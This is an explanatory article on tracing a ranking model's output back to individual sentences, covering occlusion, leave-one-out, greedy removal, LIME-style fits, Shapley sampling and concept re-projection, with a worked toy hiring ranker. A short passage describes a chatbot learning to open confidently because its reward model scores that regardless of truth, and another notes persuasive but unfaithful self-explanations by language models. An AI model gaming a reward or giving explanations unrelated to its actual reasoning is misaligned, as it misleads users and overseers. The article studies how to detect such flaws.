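# Tracing a Model's Ranking Back to Sentences by Occlusion and Concept Re-projection

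## What it means to trace a ranking back to sentences

A ranking model, or ranker, puts texts in order. Search engines use rankers to order documents for a query, and recruiters use them to order applications for a job. Most rankers give each text a score and sort by it, with no explanation of the score. Tracing a ranking back to sentences means working out which sentences in a text produced its score and therefore its place in the list.

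*Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers explain search models, includes a ranking for the query "can you do yoga from a chair". The top five documents score 9.37, 9.34, 9.31, 9.31 and 9.29. All of them are about doing yoga with a chair except the fourth, which is a buying guide to yoga ball chairs. The scores don't show why the guide ranks there. Perhaps one sentence in it answers the question, or perhaps "yoga" and "chair" just appear together often enough. A developer would leave the ranker alone in the first case and want to fix it in the second.

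### Who wants reasons at the level of sentences

Much of the demand comes from search. Anand and colleagues point to lawyers, doctors, journalists and patent examiners, who have to account for what they found and how they found it. They also cite evidence that search engines pick up gender and ethnic bias from their users' behaviour. *EXS* (2018), an early system for explaining search results, was also meant to help engineers debug rankers. Engineers have reason to examine individual sentences. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes experiments by MacAvaney and colleagues on monoBERT, a widely used ranker built on Google's language model BERT. Its scores went up when the experimenters added irrelevant sentences to the end of a text and went down when they added relevant terms there, which an auditor would miss by looking only at final scores.

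In hiring, the pressure is partly legal. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, quotes Recital 71 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, under which people subject to a purely automated decision should be able to get an explanation of it and challenge it. Online recruiting is one of the recital's own examples. (Recitals guide how courts read the regulation and do not bind by themselves, so this is weaker than a flat legal duty.)

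AI developers have a similar problem with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well, so if a confident opening sentence earns points whether or not it is true, the chatbot will learn to open confidently. Developers would like to catch this in the reward model before it affects the chatbot. However, most research on explaining rankers is about search, and its findings may not apply to hiring or reward models.

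### How rankers arrive at an order

Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, compared 22 ranking methods, which they sort into pointwise, pairwise and listwise.

A pointwise ranker, such as monoBERT, scores each text against the query separately. Ranking *n* texts takes *n* runs of the model, and editing one text doesn't change the other scores.

A pairwise ranker takes two texts at a time and picks the better one. A text's score is the number of rivals it beats, plus half a point for each tie. A hundred texts make 4,950 pairs, so practitioners often use sorting schemes that skip most of the comparisons. The judgements can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. PairRanker, one of the pairwise models that Abdallah and colleagues describe, compares two AI answers to the same request, which is close to what a reward model does.

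A listwise ranker takes the query and many texts at once and writes out a new order. Long lists do not fit into one input, so listwise rankers usually process them with a sliding window. The result depends heavily on the order of the input texts. Abdallah and colleagues rate this sensitivity as high for listwise rankers, medium for pairwise and low for pointwise.

The type of ranker determines what needs explaining. With a pointwise ranker, it is a score. With a pairwise ranker, a sentence in text A may matter when A is compared with B but not when A is compared with C. A listwise ranker may give no scores at all, and deleting a sentence from one text can change the order of the others. Anand and colleagues observe that most published methods assume the person explaining the ranking can at least see the scores.

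Rankers also differ in whether they process the query and the text together. Qiao and Liu (2019), in *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, built both kinds from the same BERT model. Their separate encoder turns the query into a vector **q** and the text into a vector **d**, and scores the pair by their cosine, cos(**q**, **d**). Their joint encoder takes the query and text as one sequence, produces a single vector **v** for the pair, and computes the score as a weighted sum of its entries, **w**·**v**. On MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and candidate answer passages, the joint encoder reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.337 (the measure is 1 when the right passage always comes first). The separate encoder reached 0.043, which is close to random. The gap has since mostly closed. When Abdallah and colleagues tested rankers on a 2019 web-search benchmark, the separate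 encoder GTR-T5-xxl scored 68.5 out of 100 and the joint encoder monoBERT scored 70.5.

The difference still matters for attribution. A separate encoder computes a text's vector before any query exists, so anything measured in that vector depends only on the text. In a joint encoder, the effect of a sentence on the vector changes with the query. Both encoders combine the words of all the sentences to produce the final vector, so neither stores a list of each sentence's contribution.

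### A ranker small enough to write down

Suppose a pointwise ranker scores job applications for a children's nurse. Application A has five sentences, S1 to S5, and the ranker applies this rule:

score(A) = 1 + 3 · [S1 or S2 is present] + 2 · [S3 and S4 are both present]

Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. S1 and S2 state the same fact, for example that the applicant has a nursing licence. S3 and S4 raise the score only when both are present. For example, one might be "I spent six years at Harrow House" and the other might explain that Harrow House is a children's hospital. S5 is filler. With all five sentences present, A scores 6 and ranks first. Its rivals B and C score 5 and 3.5, and changes to A don't affect their scores.

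Real rankers are more complicated than this one, but real texts also repeat themselves and contain sentences that depend on one another. In this example, anyone can work out the right answer from the formula.

An *attribution* is a set of numbers that measure how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a list (a₁, …, aₙ) with one importance score per token (a word or piece of a word). The list can also have one score per sentence. For A, it might be (1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0), which splits each bonus evenly between the sentences that can contribute to it. A *rationale* is a coarser kind of explanation, a subset of sentences offered as the reason for the output. For A, it could be S1, S3 and S4, since those three sentences alone keep the score at 6.

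Sentences are a sensible unit partly because they make for a shorter attribution than words do. Anand and colleagues warn that an attribution over hundreds of words is hard to take in, even when every word is familiar. A sentence also usually makes a claim that someone can check, unlike a single word such as "Harrow".

### Occlusion, from grey squares to sentences

*Occlusion* removes or masks part of the input and measures the change in the output. In Harbecke's notation, adapted to a ranker *f*, the relevance of sentence *i* is

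r(Sᵢ) = f(A) − f(A without Sᵢ)

Deleting S3 takes A from 6 to 4, so S3 gets a relevance of 2. Choosing how to remove a sentence is harder than it looks, because deleting it, blanking it out and replacing it can each give a different relevance.

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published the idea in 2008 as a way to explain any classifier. They varied one feature of the input, averaged the predictions, and took the difference from the original prediction. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) shows where this fails, using the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either 1 leaves the result at 1, so removing one value at a time makes both seem irrelevant, although together they determine the result. Removing S1 or S2 alone hides their importance in the same way.

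The name "occlusion" comes from work on images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". They used the results partly to check another of their methods. Researchers still use occlusion both to produce explanations and to evaluate them, which makes Harbecke uneasy, with some reason.

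Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) brought the method to text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased words from film reviews and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct sentiment changed. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. One was "revelatory", in a negative review that called a film flat apart from one revelatory performance. For hotel reviews, they also trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted rating, which finds combinations that single deletions miss. The text counterpart of the grey square is often a vector of zeros that replaces the word's vector, as Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*.

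Those models were all classifiers, but Qiao and Liu tested a ranker the same way. They sampled 100 MS MARCO queries, deleted one random word from each candidate passage, excluding words like "the", and scored the passage again. With their joint BERT ranker, most deletions made little difference, but a few dropped the score from nearly 1 to nearly 0. For a question about what a macchiato coffee drink is, the words that mattered most were "macchiato" and "coffee". The score of an older neural ranker in the same test depended more evenly on the words. These results are for single words in short passages, and whole sentences may not behave the same way.

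### Concept scores and re-projection

Occlusion needs only the ranker's outputs, while concept re-projection uses its internal activations. A *concept score* measures how strongly a concept, such as "relevant experience", is present in the model's representation of a text. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) defines the score in a typical way, for concepts in mathematics. It averages the model's internal activations over texts about the concept, subtracts the average over all the texts, and measures how far a new text's activation points in the resulting direction. Application A might score high on "relevant experience", but that single score covers all five of its sentences, so it doesn't show which ones raised it.

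*Re-projection* assigns such a document-level score back to the sentences that produced it. For A, it should assign "relevant experience" to S3 and S4. Some models are designed to make this easy. In *EDUCE* (2019), a text classifier, each concept must correspond to one short excerpt, so in a news item about the economy, one concept is matched to the words about retail sales recovering. Most models instead compress the whole text into one vector, which makes it hard to recover which parts of the text a score came from.

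The term "re-projection" is not settled. Much of the literature uses "concept localization", and some uses "back-projection" or "concept attribution". "Concept attribution" is ambiguous because people also use it for how much a concept contributed to the output, which is a different quantity. "Concept grounding" is ambiguous too, since *Concepts Complement Dense Semantics* (2026), a paper on matching texts with images, uses it as the name of a training objective. The word "projection" has a precedent in Zeiler and Fergus, who described a technique to "project the feature activations back to the input pixel space".

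Their photographs also show why re-projection is not enough on its own. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to some lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. Locating a feature in the input therefore does not show that the output depends on it. The same is true of a ranker. A re-projection can put "relevant experience" on exactly the right sentences of an application even if experience has no effect on the ranker's score.

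### Faithful, plausible, stable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and most later work relies on this distinction. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with this input. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person. An explanation of A's score that highlights only S3 and S4 will convince a recruiter who cares about experience, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the licence, which added 3 of the 5 points above the starting value. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not match the model's reasoning. They think this may be the worst case of all.

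They argue that human judgement therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. This matters for a proposal by Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, that every ranker should return rationales along with its ranked documents. One of their two measures compares the rationales with human judgements of which passages are relevant. This comparison is useful, but a ranker could do well on it with rationales that had no bearing on its scores. If a ranker built on a large language model is asked to explain itself, its explanation could also have no bearing on its scores. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found such self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

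*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly. An attribution is faithful if its numbers predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of intervening on the input, and if the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. If S3 has an attribution of 2, for example, deleting it should lower the score by about 2. The training condition is the harder one for occlusion to meet, because few rankers have been trained on texts with sentences missing.

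*Stability* is how little an attribution changes when the input, the run or the model changes in ways that should not matter. Suppose the applicant writes "6 years" instead of "six years" and A still scores 6, but the top-rated sentence moves from S1 to S4. Jacovi and Goldberg treat this as evidence that the attribution is unfaithful, assuming that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs that get the same output. They add that this test is better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. For example, a method that always highlights the first sentence would be perfectly stable, even though it ignores how the model reached its score.

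## Choosing whether to explain a score, a lead over a rival or a position

"Why is application A first?" could be about A's score, its lead over B, its place in the list, or the order of the whole list. The same sentence can matter a lot for one of these and not at all for another, so a practitioner has to choose which one to explain before deleting any sentences. In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) explained rankings of tabular data and treated a candidate's score, rank and presence in the top *k* as separate targets of explanation. They report that explanations of ranks complement explanations of scores.

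### One deletion, four targets

The simplest target is A's score, s(A), as in the occlusion formula.

The *margin* is A's score minus the score of a named rival:

Δ(A, B) = s(A) − s(B)

A ranks above B when the margin is positive, and the two swap places when it crosses zero.

A's position is one plus the number of texts that outscore it:

pos(A) = 1 + number of texts X with s(X) > s(A)

Sometimes only a cut-off matters, for example whether A makes a shortlist of ten. The target is then whether pos(A) ≤ *k*.

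For the whole list, the target is how well the new order agrees with the original one. Kendall's tau compares the two orders pair by pair. For *n* texts,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The rank correlation is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, gives more weight to the top of the list. The text at position *j* contributes its relevance divided by log₂(j + 1), and NDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the largest sum any order could reach.

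Here are the targets for the nurse example, where A, B and C score 6, 5 and 3.5:

| Deleted from A | A's score | Margin over B | A's position | Kendall's tau | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S1 | 6 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S3 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| S1 and S2 | 3 | −2 | 3 | −0.33 | 0.94 |
| S3, had B scored 3.9 | 4 | +0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting S3 lowers A's score by two points and moves A out of first place. If B had scored 3.9, the same deletion would still lower A's score by two points, but the ranking would not change.

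In the NDCG column, each application's relevance is its score before the deletion. It has to stay fixed, because recomputing it from the new scores would leave the new list perfectly sorted by relevance, and NDCG would be 1 after every deletion.

With a pointwise ranker, editing A can only reverse pairs that include A, so the number of reversed pairs equals the number of places A moves. Tau therefore gives the same information as the number of places moved, but on a scale that is harder to read. In a list of 100 texts, tau changes by 0.0004 when A drops one place.

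### Scores and margins

If the ranker is pointwise, deleting a sentence from A doesn't change B's score, so A's margin over B falls by exactly as much as A's score. But unlike the score, the margin has a meaningful zero, where the order flips. Deleting a sentence worth 2 points puts A below B if A led by 1 point, but not if it led by 2.1. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) treats margins as the basic unit of ranking because their signs alone determine the order.

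A score also includes whatever the candidates have in common. Suppose 3 of B's 5 points come from a nursing licence too. The licence is then the largest part of A's score, but it doesn't separate A from B. Deleting it from both applications, rather than from A alone, shows this, because A drops to 3, B drops to 2, and the margin stays at 1. In a linear ranker, where each factor *f* has a weight *w* and a value *x*, the cancellation is exact. Cheng writes the factor's contribution to the margin as w·(x_A − x_B), which is zero when A and B have the same value.

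*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) shows the same effect with a simulated hiring ranker that multiplies a candidate's score by 0.1 if the candidate does not meet the job requirements. In one test, every candidate met them. The requirements still came out as important when the individual scores were explained, but the paper's method, which explains the order, gave them a value close to zero.

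For rankers that give scores, it is usually best to explain the margin over a named rival by default. Cheng advises attributing that margin directly. Explaining two scores separately and subtracting the results can introduce baselines unrelated to the comparison.

Margins do depend on the scale of the scores, however. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores preserves their order but can change the attributions. Deleting both licence sentences lowers A's score by 3 points and deleting S3 lowers it by 2, a ratio of 1.5. If the ranker mapped its scores to the range 0 to 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the same deletions would lower A's score by 0.045 and 0.016, a ratio of 2.9. Attributions should therefore be reported with the scale used.

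Dividing a sentence's effect by the original score gives a meaningful percentage only if a score of zero means something. S3 accounts for 2 of A's 6 points, or 33%. Subtracting 5.9 from every score changes no margin or position, but A now scores 0.1 and S3 accounts for 2,000% of it. Subtracting 7 instead gives A a score of −1 and S3 a share of −200%, as if S3 had hurt the application. This can easily happen in practice because many neural rankers output unbounded scores.

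Cheng instead divides the absolute size of each contribution by the sum of all the absolute sizes. If one factor adds 3 to a margin and another takes away 2, their shares are 60% and 40%. Dividing by the margin, which is 1, would give 300% and −200%. Cheng proves that, for absolute sizes, no other way of dividing the total stays consistent when someone splits a factor in two. The shares have no signs, though, so a report should also give the signed numbers.

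When a pairwise ranker's judgements are circular, no set of scores can reproduce them, so the explanation has to target the ranker's output for the pair. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) explains that output with Shapley values, which give each part of the input its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. In its experiments, this approach produced richer explanations than methods that assume each item has a single underlying utility.

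### Positions and cut-offs

Applicants care about their position, but it is a crude measure of a sentence's effect. With B at 3.9, A can lose a third of its score without changing position. But in the search for chair yoga, the first document would drop to fifth or lower if it lost just 0.09 points.

Small score gaps are also hard to explain. In *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce how five neural rankers ordered pairs of documents, using 20 rules such as preferring the document that contains the query terms more often. The rules worked much better for pairs far apart in score than for pairs close together. The paper also points out that a ranking puts tied documents in different positions. If A drops one place across a tiny gap in score, there may be no reason worth looking for.

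When a ranking has a cut-off, another way to explain a text's position is to find the smallest edit that would move it below that cut-off. *CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) searches for the smallest set of sentences whose removal lowers a document's rank past *k*. It tries removing single sentences, starting with those that contain the most query terms, and re-ranks the document each time. If no single removal works, it tries pairs, then triples, and so on. Because it finishes each size before starting the next, the first set that works is as small as possible. The query-term count only affects how soon the search finds it.

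In one demonstration, a fake news article about 5G microchips in covid vaccines ranked third for the query "covid outbreak". Its first and last sentences contained both query terms. Removing both sentences dropped the article to 11th, outside the top ten.

The search can take a lot of computation, because each removal needs another run of the ranker and a 20-sentence document has 20 single sentences, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to remove. The answer also depends on the threshold. Removing S3 is enough to push application A out of first place, so that explanation leaves out the licence. If the threshold is third place, the smallest set is S1 and S2, and the explanation omits the experience instead. However, the search for third place shows that S1 and S2 matter together, which deleting one sentence at a time would miss.

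### The whole list

Heuss and colleagues designed RankingSHAP for rankers that use numeric features, such as a candidate's grades. To find the value of a set of features, RankingSHAP does the following:

1. It replaces every feature outside the set with a value from a background example, using the same replacements for all candidates.
2. It runs the ranker on the altered candidates.
3. It computes Kendall's tau between the new order and the original order.

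The set's value is that tau averaged over background examples, and each feature's attribution is its Shapley value. To explain the top *k*, a practitioner can restrict tau to pairs that include top-*k* documents. To explain one document, they can replace tau with the number of places it moves.

Heuss and colleagues tested this on two search datasets with 46 and 136 features, using reference attributions estimated from 65,536 samples. RankingSHAP misplaced the three most important features by an average of 0.1 places in the first dataset and 0.7 in the second. Averaging score explanations over the top five documents misplaced them by 2.7 and 24.1 places. Because the reference attributions use the same tau-based definition as RankingSHAP, this is good evidence that the method computes its target accurately and that score explanations are a poor substitute, but it doesn't show whether tau is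 the right target.

*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) uses words as features and NDCG in place of tau. It removes a word by deleting it from the query and every document. The ranker then orders the altered documents, and the NDCG of that order is the value of the remaining words. When no human relevance labels are available, the ranker's own scores can replace them. The Shapley values add up to the NDCG with all the words minus the NDCG with none.

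To evaluate an attribution, Chowdhury and colleagues keep its seven most important words and score each document by adding up the attributions of those that appear in it. They use Kendall's tau to compare the resulting order with the ranker's. For the top ten documents from a BERT ranker on MS MARCO, RankSHAP reached 0.59, RankingSHAP 0.45 and random attributions 0.12. With 100 documents, RankSHAP fell to 0.39. Across all settings, it beat the best competing method by about 26% on average.

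They also asked 30 people to put five passages in order with the help of a chart of word attributions. Agreement with the ranker was 0.56 for RankSHAP, 0.52 for RankingSHAP and 0.23 for random attributions, so people could recover some of the order without a useful explanation. (The paper's text gives RankSHAP a 19.1% lead over its strongest rival here, but these figures imply about 8%.)

Heuss and colleagues say that RankingSHAP inherits the standard properties of Shapley values, including that the attributions add up to the total change, but Chowdhury and colleagues say that it has none of them. Heuss and colleagues seem to be right, because Shapley values have these properties for any function that assigns a number to each set of features, and tau against the original order is such a function. Chowdhury and colleagues base their objection on a different formula, which measures tau between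 the ranker's order and that of a simplified copy of the ranker. However, RankingSHAP's attributions add up to a change in tau, which is harder to interpret than a change in score.

Neither evaluation used sentences. A practitioner can remove a word or a numeric feature from every candidate, but sentence S3 appears only in A. Both value functions still work when only A changes, because each deletion produces a ranking to compare, but the reported results may not hold in that case.

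A whole-list target can also hide what happens to the one text someone asked about. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four records ranked by the weighted sum of two columns. Each weight could be 1 or 2, and both are actually set to 1. Doubling only the first weight reverses the order of the top three records and leaves the fourth last. Doubling only the second moves the fourth record from last to first. Either change reverses three pairs, so with Kendall's tau as the target, both weights get a Shapley value of 3/4. With the fourth record's position as the target, the first weight gets 3/8 and the second gets −9/8, because setting the second weight to 1 keeps that record last.

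### The gap between explaining scores and explaining ranks

*NEAT-IR* (Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the ACL student research workshop, tested how well 26 classical search features, including the keyword-matching formula BM25, could predict the scores and order produced by ColBERT, a neural ranker. On 9,650 MS MARCO queries with five passages each, the features explained only 28% of the variance in ColBERT's scores. However, a model that used classical features to predict the order reached an NDCG of 0.99 out of a possible 1.

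The two tasks also relied on different features. According to the Shapley-based attributions, query length and the rarity of the query's words mattered most for predicting scores. These are the same for every passage that answers the query, so on their own they cannot rank one passage above another. The most important features for predicting the order measured how well the passage matched the query.

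The NDCG of 0.99 makes the order look more predictable than it was. Kendall's tau averaged only 0.38 per query, which corresponds to about 69% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Sukherman and colleagues attribute the difference to NDCG's emphasis on the top positions. NDCG also stays high when relevances are close together. Completely reversing the order in the nurse example, to C, B, A, still gives 0.89. The finding that scores and ranks depend on different features is more informative than the 0.99, though it comes from one ranker on a dataset where keyword matching works well.

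### Rankers that read the whole list

A listwise ranker that reads all the texts in one input processes B's words in the context of A's, so B's score depends on what A contains. Suppose deleting S3 lowers A from 6 to 4 and also raises B from 5 to 5.5, because B now has the clearest evidence of experience in the list. The margin falls by 2.5, and the drop in A's score accounts for only 2 of that. A deletion in A could also make B and C swap places while A stays where it is.

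A practitioner therefore has to rerank the whole list after each deletion, keeping the texts in the same input order, and record the result for every text. Whole-list targets are more useful here because the number of reversed pairs no longer has to match the number of places A moves. If the ranker outputs an order without scores, only targets based on that order are available.

The label "listwise" doesn't reliably indicate whether editing A will change B's score. Heuss and colleagues note that models trained to produce good lists usually still score each document separately, so editing A doesn't affect B. Conversely, a pointwise ranker can appear listwise if the surrounding software rescales the scores, for example so that they add up to 1 across the list. Any loss for A then raises the scores of B and C. An easy check is to delete a few sentences from A, one at a time, and see whether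 B's score changes.

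## Scoring sentences by removing them

Choosing a target turns the ranker into a function *f* that takes any subset of A's sentences and returns a number, such as A's margin over B. Four procedures use *f* to score sentences. They differ in which subsets they try, and each subset requires one run of the ranker, or one call. The numbers below use A's score as the target and plain deletion to remove sentences. A's margin over B would give the same attributions.

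### Leave-one-out

1. Score the full text.
2. Delete one sentence, score what remains, and put the sentence back.
3. Subtract the new score from the full score to get the sentence's attribution.
4. Do the same for every other sentence.

A text of *n* sentences takes *n* + 1 calls, so application A takes six. The attributions for S1 to S5 are 0, 0, 2, 2 and 0.

Leave-one-out gives redundant evidence a score of zero and counts jointly needed evidence twice. The licence is worth 3 points and keeps A from falling to third, but both sentences that state it score zero. The experience sentences, S3 and S4, get 2 points each for a bonus that is worth only 2 in total.

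Deleting the whole text would take A from 6 to 1, a loss of 5, but the attributions add up to 4, which hints that something is wrong with them. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025), a paper on crediting the sources behind AI-written answers, lists this mismatch as a basic weakness of leave-one-out. But attributions can have the right sum and still be wrong. If the experience bonus were 3 points, leave-one-out would give 0, 0, 3, 3 and 0, which adds up to the loss from deleting everything, and both errors would remain.

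### Greedy removal

1. Score the full text.
2. Try deleting each remaining sentence and score every result.
3. Permanently remove the sentence whose deletion lowers the score most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the shortened text until A falls below its rival, or until no deletion changes anything.

The first round takes *n* calls, the second *n* − 1, and so on. Running the procedure until the text is empty takes 1 + *n*(*n* + 1)/2 calls, which is 16 for A. The result is a rationale rather than an attribution. Finding it takes far fewer calls than CREDENCE's search through every combination, but it may not be the smallest set of sentences that works.

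On application A, S3 and S4 tie in the first round. Greedy removal takes S3, and the score falls to 4. After that, no single removal changes the score, because either S1 or S2 is enough without the other and S4 adds nothing without S3. If the procedure stops there, it reports S3 as the only reason for A's score. This avoids counting the experience twice but misses the licence. If the procedure continues, the result depends on how it breaks ties. Whichever of S1 and S2 it deletes first appears to contribute nothing, and the other then appears to contribute 3 points.

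The same search can also run forwards, starting from an empty text and adding the sentence that raises the score most. Adding S1 raises the score from 1 to 4, but no single addition raises it further, because S3 and S4 raise it only when added together. The forward search therefore makes the opposite mistake, finding the licence but missing the experience, so it is worth running both.

### Fitting a linear model to random subsets

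1. Draw *m* random subsets of the sentences.
2. Score each subset with the ranker.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which sentences are present.
4. Use the model's coefficients as the attributions.

This takes *m* calls, however long the text is. The best-known version is LIME, a method for explaining classifiers. *LIRME* (Verma and Ganguly, 2019) adapted it to search rankers, with words as the units. *Unified Framework for Pointwise Explainable Information Retrieval* (Agarwal, 2024) explains how LIRME differs from EXS, the other early adaptation. LIRME fits the regression directly to the ranker's scores, while EXS first turns each score into a probability of relevance. EXS offers three ways to do this: check whether the altered text still outscores the text in *k*th place, use the rank the altered text would get, or divide its score by the top text's score. Each gives the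 regression a different target, and the last has the same problem as percentages of a score.

LIME and LIRME give more weight to subsets that stay close to the full text. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) gives the quantity that LIRME minimises, in a version for numeric features:

Σⱼ k(Dⱼ, D) · (g(Dⱼ) − f(Dⱼ))² + α|Θ|, with k(Dⱼ, D) = exp(−dist(Dⱼ, D)²/h)

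Here D is the original text, each Dⱼ is an altered version, g is the linear model and Θ is its coefficients. The last term pushes small coefficients towards zero. *h* controls how quickly the weight falls as the altered text differs more from the original.

That setting can change which sentences appear to matter. Application A has only 32 subsets, so the model can be fitted to all of them (here without the penalty term). With equal weights, the coefficients for S1 to S5 are 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 and 0. With a very small *h*, only the full text and the single deletions count, and the coefficients become 0, 0, 2, 2 and 0, which are the leave-one-out values. Two analysts could both report using LIRME and disagree about whether the licence matters. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) also reports that LIRME and EXS explanations are often unstable, with minor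 changes to a document producing substantially different explanations.

Even the equal-weight fit describes this ranker badly. It correctly predicts that deleting S1 and S2 together lowers A's score by 3 points. But it predicts a drop of 1.5 for deleting S1 alone, when the true drop is 0, and a drop of 1 for deleting S3, when the true drop is 2. Over all 32 subsets, the linear model explains two thirds of the variance in A's score. Anyone using this procedure should score some extra subsets left out of the fit and compare those scores with the linear model's predictions.

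### Sampling Shapley values

The Shapley value of a sentence Sᵢ is

φ(Sᵢ) = Σ_T [ |T|! (*n* − |T| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ f(T with Sᵢ) − f(T) ]

where the sum runs over every subset T of the other sentences. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the sentences in T come before Sᵢ. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ calls, which is 32 for application A and over a million for a text of 20 sentences. The usual alternative is to sample:

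1. Shuffle the sentences into a random order.
2. Start from an empty text and add the sentences in that order, putting each one back in its original position.
3. Record how much each addition changes the score.
4. Repeat for *M* orders and average the changes for each sentence.

This takes *M*(*n* − 1) + 2 calls, since every order shares the empty text and the full text.

In application A, S1 adds 3 points if it comes before S2 and nothing if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 1.5. S3 adds 2 points only if S4 is already there, so its value is 1. The five values are 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 and 0. They sum to 5, the whole effect of the text.

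How many orders to sample is harder to say. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, prove a bound on the error. If the scores of all the subsets lie within a range of width *B*, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within

B · √(2 ln(2*n*/δ) / *M*)

of the true value. (Their version has a second term, because they estimate *f* with a trained network.) A's scores run from 1 to 6, so *B* is 5. With 50 orders and 95% confidence, the bound is 2.3 points, which is more than any sentence's true value. Getting it down to half a point takes about 1,060 orders. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the typical error is much smaller. For S1, 50 orders give a standard error of about 0.2.

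One improvement that takes little compute is to pair each random order with its reverse, which Patel and colleagues include among their baselines. Adding A's sentences from S1 to S5 changes the score by 3, 0, 0, 2 and 0. Adding them from S5 to S1 gives changes of 0, 3, 2, 0 and 0, again listed from S1 to S5. Averaging the two changes for each sentence gives its exact Shapley value after only ten calls. The pairing is exact whenever the score contains no interaction among three or more sentences. Real rankers won't be that simple, but the pairing should still help where most interactions involve two sentences.

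### Detecting redundant and jointly needed sentences

Removing pairs exposes both of the failures of leave-one-out. For two sentences, take the loss from deleting them together and subtract the two losses from deleting them separately:

I(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = loss(both) − loss(Sᵢ) − loss(Sⱼ)

For S1 and S2, this is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. A positive number means that the sentences can substitute for each other. For S3 and S4, it is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. A negative number means that the sentences depend on each other. Every other pair in A gives zero. Testing all pairs takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls in addition to those for leave-one-out.

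Deleting sentences in pairs is not always enough. If the applicant mentions the licence in three sentences, deleting any two of them still does not lower the score. One solution is to delete all the sentences that state the same fact together. But a person has to judge which sentences those are, and the ranker may treat two paraphrases differently.

Scoring each sentence alone is another way to find redundancy, and it doesn't require any grouping. It takes *n* more calls, plus one for the empty text:

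| Sentence | Loss when deleted | Gain when alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| S2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| S3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a sentence scores high alone but deleting it doesn't lower the application's score, the rest of the text contains one or more substitutes for it. If a sentence adds nothing alone but deleting it lowers the score, its effect depends on other text. Scores for single sentences may be erratic, though, because the ranker wasn't trained on anything like a one-sentence application.

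The Shapley column does not show these differences. A value of 1.5 could mean that a sentence always adds 1.5 points, or that it adds 3 points half the time. A different ranker that starts at 1 and adds 1.5 points each for S1 and S2 and 1 point each for S3 and S4 would give application A the same score and the same Shapley values. Deleting S1 would lower A to 4.5 under that ranker, putting it below B, but would not change its score under the original one. The applicant cannot tell from the Shapley values which of these will happen.

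Averaging also splits the credit for repeated evidence among the sentences that contain it. If four sentences mention the licence, each gets a Shapley value of 0.75 and ranks below S3, although the licence still contributes 3 points overall. A reader who looks only at the top two sentences would conclude that the ranking depends mainly on experience. Reports should therefore give the value of a group of duplicates as well as the values of its members.

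### ContextCite

Most recent work on these procedures concerns question answering, where the task is to find which sentences in a supplied text led a language model to its answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for this work. It distinguishes *contributive* attribution, which identifies the sentences that caused the answer, from *corroborative* attribution, which identifies sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, that sentence caused the answer but doesn't support it. Tracing a ranking is a contributive task because it looks for the sentences that caused the ranking.

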